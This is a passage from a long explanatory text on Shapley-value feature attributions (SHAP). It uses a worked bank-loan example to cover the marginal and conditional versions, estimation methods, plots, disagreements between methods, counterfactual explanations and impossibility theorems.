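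*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) applied the rule to single predictions. The features are the players, and the payoff of a group of features is how much the expected prediction changes when only their values are known, compared with when no values are known.

The simpler method of hiding one feature at a time and measuring how much the prediction changes can miss features that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show this with the expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two parts is true. Hiding either part leaves the answer certain, so this method gives neither part any credit. Shapley's rule also covers the case where both parts are hidden. If each part is equally likely to be true or false, the expression then has a ¾ chance of being true. Learning both parts raises this chance to 1, and each part gets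 half of the increase, or ⅛.

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so software fills the gap with values from a reference group, such as past applicants, and averages the resulting predictions. It chooses these values regardless of the known features when computing *marginal Shapley values*, and chooses values that fit the known features when computing *conditional Shapley values*.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP. They showed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number for each feature. They also proved that, among explanations of this kind, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the starting value and the numbers add up to the prediction; a missing feature gets zero; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless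 of which other features are present, that feature's number does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether the split matches people's intuition. They told 30 people about a sickness score that is 5 for someone with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for someone with both, and 0 for someone with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, whichever symptom is counted first adds 5 and the other subtracts 3, so each gets an average of +1 across the two orders. In this test and a similar one, people's answers agreed much more closely with the Shapley values than with other methods. But the participants knew how the scores worked, so the tests don't show whether such numbers help anyone understand an unfamiliar model.

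### The refused applicant

The applicant has no high income, a clean payment record and a postcode outside the affluent areas. Half of all applicants have a high income and half have a clean record, so a missing income is worth 20 points on average and a missing payment record 15. Adding the features in the order income, payment record, postcode gives:

| Known features | Calculation | Average score | Change |
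|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 + 20 + 15 | 55 | |
| Income | 20 + 0 + 15 | 35 | −20 |
| Income and payment record | 20 + 0 + 30 | 50 | +15 |
| All three | 20 + 0 + 30 | 50 | 0 |

Starting with payment record instead raises the average to 70, a change of +15. Postcode then leaves it at 70, and income lowers it to 50, a change of −20. Unlike the sickness score, the formula only adds points, so each feature's change is the same in all six orders. The Shapley values are therefore −20 for income, +15 for payment record and 0 for postcode.

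A formula of this kind allows a shortcut. Each feature's value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's figure and the average, which is 40 × (0 − 0.5) = −20 for income and 30 × (1 − 0.5) = +15 for payment record. Lundberg and Lee give this shortcut but wrongly use the formula's constant as the starting value. Here the constant is 20, so the numbers would add up to 15. The correct starting value is the average prediction, 55.

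These values explain why the applicant scored 50 instead of the average of 55, but the bank lends only at 60 or above. No applicant actually scores 55, and the bank would refuse one who did. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that the average may be an outcome nobody would expect. The applicant needs 10 more points, but the explanation includes neither that number nor the threshold.

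Kumar and colleagues also question the additivity condition, because adding two games together often has no clear meaning. Without this condition, other rules become possible, including one that divides the gap equally among all features that aren't dummies. That rule would give the applicant −2.5 for income and −2.5 for payment record, even though a clean record raises the score. They concede that additivity seems necessary to get meaningful numbers from a model that adds up points. Their objection is stronger for other models, such as one that multiplies several independent features that each average zero. Shapley values then give every feature an equal share of the prediction, even if one feature's value is much larger than the rest.

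### Getting the numbers for larger models

Each feature can be known or missing, so a model with d features has 2^d combinations to evaluate. The loan model has 8, a model with 10 features has 1,024, and one with 30 has more than a billion. For each combination, the software also has to average predictions over the reference group.

One way to reduce the work is to estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did. With the sickness score, a single random order would credit fever with either +5 or −3. An average over 100 random orders would typically miss the true value of +1 by about 0.4, and halving that error would take 400 orders.

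*KernelSHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works for any model and uses its predictions more efficiently:

1. Choose a sample of combinations of known and missing features.
2. For each combination, fill in the missing features from the reference group and average the predictions.
3. Find the formula that best fits these averages, using the overall average as its starting value and one number for each known feature.

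When fitting the formula, KernelSHAP gives the most weight to combinations in which nearly all or nearly none of the features are known, because these are the most informative about single features. With 10 features, a combination with one known feature gets 70 times as much weight as one with five. If the sample includes every combination, the fitted numbers are exactly the Shapley values.

Smaller samples give estimates that vary more from run to run. Lundberg and Lee measured this by repeating the calculation 200 times at each sample size, for one decision tree with 10 features and another that used 3 of its 100 features. KernelSHAP needed fewer predictions than sampling random orders to reach similar accuracy, but two analysts who explain the same score can still get different numbers. KernelSHAP forces its numbers to add up to the prediction, so a correct total doesn't show that the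 split is accurate. A better check is to repeat the calculation and see how much the numbers change.

*TreeSHAP* avoids sampling for decision trees and models that combine many trees. Where a tree splits on a known feature, the algorithm follows the applicant's branch. Where it splits on a missing feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. It tracks all the combinations as it goes, so the work depends on the size of the trees and doesn't double with every extra feature. Because of additivity, it can explain each tree separately and then combine the results. The results contain no sampling error, but if a tree splits on a feature that changes nobody's score, this version can still give that feature a share.

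### Three plots

The SHAP package draws several kinds of plot from these numbers.

A *waterfall plot* explains one prediction, starting from the average prediction at the bottom and ending at the actual prediction at the top. Each feature has a bar, with the longest at the top, but this order is unrelated to the order in which the model works. Red bars point right and raise the prediction, while blue bars point left and lower it. For the refused applicant, the plot starts at 55, stays there for postcode, moves right to 70 for the clean record, and moves left to 50 for income. If there are many features, the package merges the smallest into one bar, where positive and negative values can cancel out.

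Analysts use a *beeswarm plot* to show many predictions at once. Each feature has a row, and each applicant is a dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position is the feature's Shapley value for that applicant, and its colour shows whether the feature's own value is high (red) or low (blue). Dots pile up where many applicants have similar Shapley values. In the income row for the loan model, half the dots are blue, at −20, and half are red, at +20. The payment row has clusters at −15 and +15, and all the postcode dots are at zero. Position and colour together show the direction of a feature's effect, so red dots on the left would mean that a high figure lowers the score.

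A *bar chart of mean absolute values* reduces each row to one number. The software drops the minus signs before averaging, since positive and negative values would otherwise cancel out. The loan model's bars are 20 long for income, 15 for payment record and 0 for postcode. Each bar shows how far a feature typically moves scores from the average, but not in which direction. The bars are also on a different scale from the permutation figures, which come from squared errors.

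### What the bar chart hides

The bar chart can hide small minorities just as a permutation ranking can. For the recent arrivals, the 1% of applicants who lose 40 points, the feature's Shapley value is −39.6, and for everyone else it is +0.4:

| Summary of the Shapley values | Income | Payment record | Recent arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 20 | 15 | 0.8 |
| Range, from lowest to highest | 40 | 30 | 40 |

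The third bar would be almost invisible on a bar chart of the averages, but its feature ties with income for the largest range.

*Summarize with Caution*, a 2021 study by Okeson, Caruana and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Washington, found the same problem in real data. The researchers trained a model on American census records from 1994 to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, compared with 0.43 for weekly working hours. But capital gains were among the three most influential features for only 20% of people, while working hours were among the top three for 34%. Capital losses ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extremely large losses.

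A single unusual case can determine the range, so Okeson and colleagues also measured a typical range, which leaves out the top and bottom 5% of values. In a model of people's risk of dying, red and white blood cell counts both had large ranges, but only the white count also had a large typical range. The white count therefore mattered for a sizeable group of patients, while the red count's range may have come from outliers. For the loan model's recent arrivals, the typical range would be zero, so this measure would hide them again.

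Okeson and colleagues first interviewed ten developers who had experience with such tools, all of whom used mean absolute values somewhere in their work. Seven of them then examined a model, first with the usual bar chart and then with charts of all four measures. With the usual chart, most based their description of the model on a few top features. The other charts made them less sure of those descriptions, and some began looking for why the charts differed. One developer noticed patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, probably because the figures were missing or mistyped.

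Seven people is a small sample, and everyone saw the usual chart first, so some of the added caution may have come from spending longer with the model. But participants had access to a beeswarm plot of the full distribution from the start and were still overconfident. Several doubted they would have time to compare four charts in their own work. A quicker habit would be to check the range next to the average and look at the beeswarm rows where the two disagree.

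### When one number per feature is enough

All these plots give each feature one number per prediction. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) examines when that is enough. An *additive model* calculates a separate amount for each feature and adds them up, as the loan formula does. Many other models contain *interactions*, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. Shapley values divide the effect of an interaction equally among the features involved, so the reader can't see that there was one. Fever's value of +1 in the sickness score looks as if the model always adds one point for a fever.

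Enouen and Liu proved, for conditional Shapley values, that the numbers are sure to answer questions about a model correctly only if it has no interactions. They suggest a practical check: train an additive model on the same data. If it is as accurate as the original model, Shapley values are generally trustworthy for that data. Their own tests gave mixed results:

| Task | Measure | Neural network | Additive model | Additive model plus some interactions |
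|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly demand for shared bikes | Error | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Type of tree on a plot of land | Accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species in a photograph | Accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

The plain additive model can fail on the bike data because the hour of the day affects demand differently on working days and at weekends, so no single amount for 8 a.m. is right for both. On the bird photographs, the additive model handled small patches of the image separately and lost about half the accuracy. Enouen and Liu conclude that Shapley values oversimplify image models of this kind.

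The check is useful but not conclusive, because two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about particular people. Enouen and Liu's theory also implies that conditional values can blur the overlap between related features, such as income and postcode, even when a formula is additive. If an additive model matches the original, a bank has a good reason to use it instead and read the points straight from it. Enouen and Liu also favour this approach, and their method, InstaSHAP, trains an additive model that produces its Shapley values without a separate calculation for each case.

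### Who can use them, and the first mistakes

Shapley values are best suited to developers, and to analysts who have learned to read the plots. They can reveal that an applicant's score depends on a wrong entry, or that a model relies on a feature it shouldn't. Even specialists need training. In research by Harmanpreet Kaur and others, described by Kumar and colleagues, many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for release. Kumar and colleagues also cite a case in which managers declared a model useful because its top features matched their expectations. Even Okeson and colleagues, whose paper had SHAP's co-inventor Scott Lundberg as a contributor, mistakenly write that the values add up to the prediction. The values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

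Lay readers may mistake a Shapley value for a percentage. Income's −20 is a number of points, not 20% of the decision. Converting the values into shares of the total gives nonsensical results. The applicant's gap is −5 points, so income would account for 400% of it and payment record for −300%.

A Shapley value is just as easy to mistake for a weight in the formula. Income has a weight of 40, but its Shapley value is −20 because half of all applicants have a high income. Someone who expected a high income to add only 20 points would predict a score of 70, but the formula gives 90.

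A positive value also doesn't mean that a feature is good in general, or that more of it would be better. Payment record has a value of +15 for this applicant and −15 for anyone with a missed payment. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature, x, that averages zero, and the score 2 − (x − 1)². Someone with x = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2. The average score is 0, so the Shapley value is +2. This person might see a positive value for an above-average x and try to raise x further, but at x = 2 the score would fall to 1. The patient with a fever and a cough could make a similar mistake. Fever has a value of +1, but without the fever the sickness score would rise from 2 to 5.

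## Three choices that change a Shapley value

The refused applicant's Shapley values are −20 for income, +15 for payment record and 0 for postcode, but other sets of values for the same prediction are also correct. Shapley's conditions lead to a single way of dividing a payoff only once someone has specified the players and what each group of them can earn. The rules of the glove game specify both. With a model, an analyst has to decide what it means for a feature to be missing, what counts as a feature, and which output to divide up. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that with so many versions in use, the proof that Shapley's rule is unique loses its meaning.

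### What a missing feature means

Marginal Shapley values fill in missing features from the whole reference group, and conditional ones only from members who match the known features. A third version, *fixed-baseline* Shapley values, uses the entries of one chosen reference case. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". For the refused applicant, the three versions give these results:

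| Source of the missing entries | Starting value | Income | Postcode | Payment record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline: an applicant who scored 90 | 90 | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed baseline: an applicant who scored 60 | 60 | −40 | 0 | +30 |
| Marginal: all applicants | 55 | −20 | 0 | +15 |
| Marginal: approved applicants only | 75 | −40 | 0 | +15 |
| Conditional: all applicants | 55 | −12 | −8 | +15 |

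Every row adds up to 50. The applicant's clean payment record contributes 0 points when the applicant is compared with someone who also has one, and 30 points when compared with someone who doesn't. A bank that wanted to play down the clean record could truthfully publish the first row.

The last row gives postcode −8, although the formula never uses it. Only 10% of applicants from outside the affluent areas have a high income. Learning the applicant's postcode first therefore lowers the expected score from 55 to 39, a change of −16, and learning the income afterwards lowers it by another 4 points. In the other order, income lowers the expected score by 20 and postcode then changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives −12 for income and −8 for postcode. Payment record is unrelated to both, so its value stays at +15.

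Other versions are possible. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value and also tried them out with fraud analysts. It found that the two versions that ignore the known features mostly agreed, while the conditional version's results reflected relationships in the data more than the model's behaviour.

### True to the model or true to the data

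Researchers disagree about whether postcode should get any credit. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make a causal argument for the marginal version. They distinguish a fact about a person from the entry that the software receives. Even if income and postcode are connected in the world, for whatever reason, anyone with access to the model can change the postcode entry without changing the income entry. Doing so never changes the score, so postcode should get zero credit.

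Their simplest example is a model that copies its first input and ignores its second. The two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is ½ above its average, and the conditional version credits each input with ¼.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model of how diabetes progresses, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven, which could mislead a fairness audit.

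The best argument for the conditional version is that it can expose a stand-in for a protected trait. If a law forbids lenders to score people by neighbourhood, the marginal value of 0 suggests that the bank complies, but the conditional value of −8 shows that the score still carries information about where people live. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes this use but adds that a simple check for correlations can also find stand-ins. In the loan example, the approval rates of 90% and 10% show the problem more plainly than any Shapley value.

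The conditional version is also poor at showing how the bank produces the gap. The blended model, which gives 20 points each for income and postcode, also scores this applicant 50:

| Version | Income model: income, postcode | Blended model: income, postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −20, 0 | −10, −10 |
| Conditional | −12, −8 | −10, −10 |

The conditional values differ by only 2 points between a bank that ignores postcode and one that weighs it as heavily as income. An auditor who needs to tell these banks apart should use the marginal version.

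Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they tested this on two problems. In one, they trained a model to predict defaults using data from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more than following the conditional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in an additive formula the marginal value is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average.

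The second problem was to find which genes influence the response to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Their model tended to use one gene from each group of related ones. The conditional version spread credit across the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. Marginal values did about as well when applied to a different model that spread its weights across related genes. That model took seconds to train, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. So even when the aim is to learn about the world, changing the model may be better than using conditional values.

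### Impossible cases and missing matches

The marginal version shares a serious weakness with permutation importance. It fills in a postcode regardless of income, which creates people who may not exist. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model whose third feature is always the product of the other two. Filling in the third separately almost always breaks this rule.

Suppose income and postcode agreed for every applicant. Each applicant would then get the same score from a formula with 40 points for income as from one with 40 points for postcode. But the refused applicant's marginal values would be −20 for income and 0 for postcode under the first formula, and the reverse under the second. They differ only because the marginal version also scores invented applicants whose income and postcode disagree. The conditional version would give each feature −10 under both formulas.

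The conditional version avoids impossible people but needs enough real people who match. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that when every entry in a person's file is unique, as exact salaries and account balances often are, whichever feature comes first identifies the person and gets the whole gap. All features therefore end up with equal shares. If the refused applicant's three features were all unique, each would get −1.7. Analysts can count near matches as matches, but then the results depend on how close a match has to be.

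Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, but KernelSHAP takes a shortcut and computes the marginal version, which fills in missing features regardless of the known ones. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined that way. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP default to the marginal version. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) recommend using that default for tabular data and also discussing the conditional version when features are inherently closely related. This is sensible advice for a bank, because a refused applicant is asking about the bank's model.

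### What counts as a player

Splitting one feature into two can change the values of all the others. Kumar and colleagues proved this for the conditional version by adding an exact copy of a feature. Suppose the bank's files also contain a branch code that always matches the postcode column. Income contributes −20 when it comes before every postcode column and −4 otherwise. With one such column, income comes first in half the orders. With two, it comes first in only a third:

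| Columns in the explanation | Income | Postcode | Branch code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and postcode | −12 | −8 | |
| Income, postcode and branch code | −9.3 | −5.3 | −5.3 |

The two location columns now total −10.7 and outweigh income, although the model uses neither. With nine identical location columns, income's value would shrink to −5.6. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different figures only because one included a redundant feature.

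In the marginal version, a copy that the model ignores gets zero and leaves the other features' values unchanged, but a copy that the model uses can still mislead. If the bank had two identical income columns and the formula gave 20 points for each, each column would get −10. Payment record, at +15, would then top the list, and a reader could miss that income mattered more, with a combined value of −20.

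Ordinary data preparation has similar effects. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) uses data with 12 recognisable features, which become 106 columns when encoded for the model. A feature split across many columns can look minor when the columns are ranked separately, so the publisher should group each feature's columns before drawing a chart.

### Words in a prompt and regions of an image

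A chatbot has no fixed list of features, so researchers choose players from the text. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) treats adjectives in the prompt as the players and the accuracy of the model's answers as the payoff. In *TracLLM* (2025), the players are passages of a long prompt. The payoff is 1 if the model gives the same output when the prompt contains only the chosen passages, and 0 otherwise.

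*TokenShapley* (2025) calculates values for *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and adds them up to get a sentence's value. This total can differ from the value the sentence would get as a single player, just as the two location columns got −10.7 together while one alone got −8. *SCAR* (2025), which divides credit among parts of a model's response during training, treats the choice between tokens, phrases and sentences as a setting. Smaller units give more detail but take more computation.

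Suppose a bank's chatbot quotes an overdraft fee after reading two documents. If either document alone is enough for the answer, each gets a Shapley value of ½. They get the same values if the chatbot needs both, even though removing one document would lose the answer only in the second case.

Such values can show which parts of a prompt an answer depended on. That helps a bank check whether its chatbot took the fee from the current price list or from an old email. They can't show whether the price list is right. They also leave out whatever the model learned in training, because only the text in the prompt is among the players. Sarpong and Commey describe attribution for large language models as largely an open problem, partly because the same prompt can produce different responses and partly because nobody has settled on the right unit of attribution. Users shouldn't take a highlighted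 sentence as a record of the model's reasoning.

For images, the players can be single pixels, square patches or *superpixels* (patches of similar neighbouring pixels). *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) instead uses shapes, such as "small circle" or "large elongated structure", and argues that changing the unit changes the explanation. People can name shapes and compare them across pictures. To leave a shape out, the software paints it mid-grey. A grey object may get little credit because painting it grey hardly changes the picture.

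### What the payoff is

An analyst can divide up the score, the decision or the size of the model's error. For the refused applicant, the marginal version gives:

| Payoff | Income | Payment record |
|---|---|---|
| Score | −20 points | +15 points |
| Chance of approval | −50 percentage points | 0 |
| Reduction in squared error, if the applicant's repayment rating is 50 | +100 | −75 |

A clean payment record raises the score but doesn't affect the decision, because at a threshold of 60 everyone with a high income gets a loan and nobody else does. A bank that tells an applicant their clean record "counted in their favour" is right about the score, but the applicant may wrongly infer that it improved their chances of getting the loan.

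The signs are reversed in the last row. With no features known, the expected score of 55 is 5 points from the rating. Learning the payment record alone moves the score to 70, further from the rating, and adding income lowers it again. When the payoff is an error, or *loss*, a positive value can mean that a feature made the prediction more accurate, whether it raised or lowered the score.

Many models predict a probability, which they first calculate as *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The choice between the two can reverse a ranking. Suppose a different model gives someone a 50% chance of repaying. They have a guarantor and have never been bankrupt. In the reference group nobody has a guarantor, which halves the odds, and 20% have been bankrupt, which divides the odds by 100. The two traits have these marginal values:

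| Payoff | Never bankrupt | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | +0.92 | +0.69 |
| Probability | +8.2 percentage points | +15.0 percentage points |

Bankruptcy has a very large effect on the log-odds, but the same effect looks smaller on the probability scale because a probability can't fall below zero. The +0.69 means that the odds doubled, not that the probability rose by 69 percentage points.

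### How often explanations disagree

Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four tasks. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Much of this disagreement is unsurprising because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same features and treat missing ones alike, and then measuring the sampling error, before concluding that they really disagree. *GRANITE* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to interactions and related features, and divides the data into regions where these matter less.

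*XALIGN* (2026) compared TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's predictions near one case. On German credit data, the three methods gave similar patterns for features such as the length and size of the loan, but they did not always agree on the direction or size of an effect. When the methods agree, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. They could still share a flaw, since KernelSHAP and LIME both test the model on unrealistic cases.

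KernelSHAP can even rank a different feature first from one run to the next. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran KernelSHAP five times per case, with a new random reference group of 100 people each time. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, one of them also about credit, the top feature stayed first in about 96–97% of runs. The values usually moved little, so the features that swapped places probably had nearly equal values, which a ranked list doesn't show.

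Summarising the reference group as a few typical cases made the runs agree much more, but the top three features then often differed from those computed with the full group, so stable results are not necessarily accurate. An explanation can also be unstable even when the model's prediction is confident.

Two models can also give the same prediction for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examined pairs of models that agreed on a case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of these pairs, at least one of the top three SHAP features differed, and in 8.0% none of the three matched. Each explanation is correct for its own model, so the reasons on a refusal letter may depend on which of several similar models the bank chose.

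*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two related features have equal effects, any model whose Shapley values rank one first has an equally accurate counterpart whose values rank the other first. This is also true of conditional Shapley values, so switching to them doesn't solve the problem.

People can build models whose explanations hide the use of a protected feature, so a harmless-looking explanation does not prove that the model is fair.

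### What to publish beside the values

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report such explanations, starting with the output, the definition of a feature and the reference. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting results from several runs instead of one. For a bank, five facts would cover most of this:

| What to state | For the refused applicant |
|---|---|
| The output and its units | The score in points, not the decision |
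| What counts as a feature | Income, postcode and payment record, with no grouping |
| The reference group and its average | All applicants, who average 55 |
| How the software fills in missing features | Regardless of the known ones (marginal) |
| How much the values vary between runs | Not at all, because the calculation covers all eight combinations |

The label "marginal" matters most to anyone who suspects discrimination. A specialist can tell from it that postcode's Shapley value of zero describes the model's use of the postcode entry, not approval rates by area. Most customers would need the bank to explain this in plain words.

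## What a person refused by a model can learn from feature contributions

A bank can give a refused applicant a correct set of Shapley values, and the applicant can still draw a false conclusion from them. The reasoning usually goes like this:

1. My income made a large negative contribution.
2. So my income caused the refusal.
3. So a higher income would reverse it.

All three statements are true for the applicant who scored 50. Income contributed −20 points, and with a high income the score would have been 90. But neither of the inferences introduced by "so" is reliable in general.

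### Where the argument breaks

Suppose a bank approves an applicant only if income and payment record are both good, and somebody fails on both. The bank explains the refusal by comparing this person with an approved applicant, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. If we start from the approved applicant and swap in the low income first, the result drops from 1 to 0, and swapping in the missed payments then changes nothing. Income therefore gets −1 and payment record gets 0. In the other order, payment record gets −1 and income gets 0. Each feature's Shapley value is its average over the two orders, which is −½.

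If this person finds a better-paid job and reapplies, the bank will refuse them again because of the missed payments. At a bank that approves anyone who is good on at least one of the two, the new job would be enough. Yet the contributions are the same at both banks:

| The bank approves if | Income | Payment record | What would reverse the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are good | −½ | −½ | Repairing both |
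| At least one is good | −½ | −½ | Repairing either |

A Shapley value obscures what a refused applicant would need to change. Kumar and colleagues point out that it averages the effects of several changes, and changing one input alone is only one of them, even when the comparison is with a desirable outcome. At the first bank, changing only income corresponds to the order in which income comes last. Its contribution in that order is 0, so that change alone would not reverse the refusal.

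Inferring the cause of a refusal from feature contributions is also doubtful. At the first bank, low income was enough for a refusal, but the bank would have refused this person even without it. Kumar and colleagues cite Peter Lipton's argument that people prefer explanations that name a necessary cause over those that name a merely sufficient one. By that standard, neither failing explains this refusal well by itself.

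It helps to keep four claims apart:

| Claim about income | How to check it | For the person who failed both tests at the first bank |
|---|---|---|
| It contributed −½ | Repeat the calculation with the same reference case | True |
| The income entry made the difference in the model | Change the entry and rerun the model | False, unless the payment entry changes too |
| Low income makes people less likely to repay | Study borrowers, ideally with an experiment | The model can't show this |
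| This person can get a loan by earning more | Find out what they can change, then rerun the model with every entry that would change | False |

The last two checks need information from outside the model. Changing the fact behind one entry may change others. For example, if the model also counted years with the current employer, an applicant who took a better-paid job elsewhere could raise one entry and lower another.

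### Naming a change instead

A counterfactual explanation starts from the decision the applicant wants and looks for the smallest change that would produce it. In symbols, x is the applicant's current entries, and the software searches for entries x′ that

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to score(x′) ≥ threshold

For the applicant who scored 50, there are only three single changes to try:

| Change | New score | Decision |
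|---|---|---|
| High income | 90 | Approved |
| Affluent postcode | 50 | Refused |
| A missed payment | 20 | Refused |

The explanation is therefore "with a high income, you would have scored 90 and got the loan". The applicant needed only 10 more points, but the model records income only as high or not high, so the smallest possible change adds 40. At the bank that requires applicants to pass both tests, the explanation for somebody who failed both would list both changes, whereas the two values of −½ don't show that both are needed.

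Several equally small changes may each be enough to reverse a refusal. With the threshold at 50, an applicant who scores 20 and has neither a high income nor a clean record could get a loan with either one. A clean record would raise the score to 50, and a high income would raise it to 60. If the bank mentions only income, someone on a fixed pension may give up, although a year or two of regular payments might have been enough. Some software, such as DiCE, offers several different counterfactuals for this reason.

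The person may also be unable to make the change. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) describes how to restrict the search by ruling out features people can't control, allowing age only to rise, and limiting the total change, since few people can double their income quickly. Somebody has to choose these limits, and the bank knows little about what a particular customer can manage.

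A search for a counterfactual can also end at an unusual case, where a flexible model's score may be unreliable. For example, only 2.5% of applicants have a high income, a clean record and a postcode outside the affluent areas. Fokkema and colleagues cite research that found a high risk of counterfactuals lying far from any real case.

A counterfactual doesn't guarantee approval, because the bank may retrain the model or raise its threshold before the applicant returns. It also gives little information about fairness, because an applicant told only about income won't learn how approval rates differ by area.

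### Two impossibility theorems

A bank might hope to avoid the search by using a better attribution method. Two theorems limit how far that can work.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that, like SHAP, have two properties. First, the feature contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Second, if a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the same contribution as it would in a model with only that feature's effect.

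The theorem says that for any attribution a feature could receive, and any way the model could behave near the applicant's value, some model combines the two. Here is a small case with one feature. Incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 (in thousands), and the applicant earns 40:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | income + 10 | 90 − income up to 50, then rising by 0.6 per thousand |
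| Average score | 60 | 60 |
| Score at 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Shapley value of income | −10 | −10 |
| Score at 45 | 55 | 45 |

A small raise helps under model A and hurts under model B, but the Shapley value is −10 in both models. Model B would be a strange rule for a lender to choose, but a flexible model can learn dips that nobody intended.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and that the reference group includes people outside the range in question. It also assumes a family of models flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way farther away, as neural networks can. Under these assumptions, no test based on the attribution alone is guaranteed to beat random guessing about the model's local behaviour. This worst-case result doesn't apply to simple linear formulas, where most attribution methods recover the model's behaviour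 correctly, and it doesn't show that SHAP is usually wrong.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether SHAP and other methods could predict if raising a feature slightly would increase the output more than lowering it. SHAP's accuracy was close to that of random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. The results are a problem for anyone who uses SHAP to advise customers on small improvements, but they matter less to a developer who wants to know why a score is far from the average.

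They recommend rerunning the model with changed inputs instead. Suppose a bank wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five randomly chosen trials detect such an effect with a probability of over 90%. Testing ten features together takes about 20,000 trials, which is still feasible for a bank.

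Fokkema and colleagues proved that, for some continuous models, no attribution method can provide both *recourse* and *robustness*. Recourse means that if the applicant can reach a good outcome, the explanation points towards it. Robustness means that a tiny difference between two applicants doesn't cause a jump in their explanations.

For example, a lender might score loans by how many months their length differs from 36 and approve scores of 12 or more. It would then refuse loans between 24 and 48 months. Suppose applicants can change the length they ask for by up to 15 months. An applicant who asks for 30 months can get approved only by asking for a shorter loan, and one who asks for 42 months only by asking for a longer one. Between 33 and 39 months, either change works. If the advice has to change gradually from "shorter" to "longer", it must be zero somewhere in that range, where an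 applicant would get no advice despite having two remedies. If it doesn't change gradually, two applicants who ask for almost the same loan can get opposite advice.

Counterfactual explanations always provide recourse when it exists, so they can change abruptly when an application changes only slightly. Some models avoid this conflict between recourse and stability. For example, if every mixture of two approvable applications is also approvable, the nearest remedy is unique and changes gradually. But Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict in most non-trivial models, since even a simple quadratic formula can cause it.

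They would put recourse first, which is surely right for someone who wants a loan. They also suggest giving people several remedies instead of one. The lender above could tell everyone it refuses that it approves loans of up to 24 months or at least 48, so nobody would get contradictory advice.

One of the three had struggled to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card, which inspired another of their tests. They built a checker that requires contrast between a person and the background. For one rejected photo, SHAP and the other methods they tried produced a flat picture that didn't show what to change, although darkening the background would have got the photo accepted.

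### Can an irrelevant feature get the largest value?

Another group of critics argues that Shapley values can highlight the wrong features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) starts from *sufficient* sets of features, whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

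A two-feature example in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, shows the conflict. All four combinations are equally common:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1½ |
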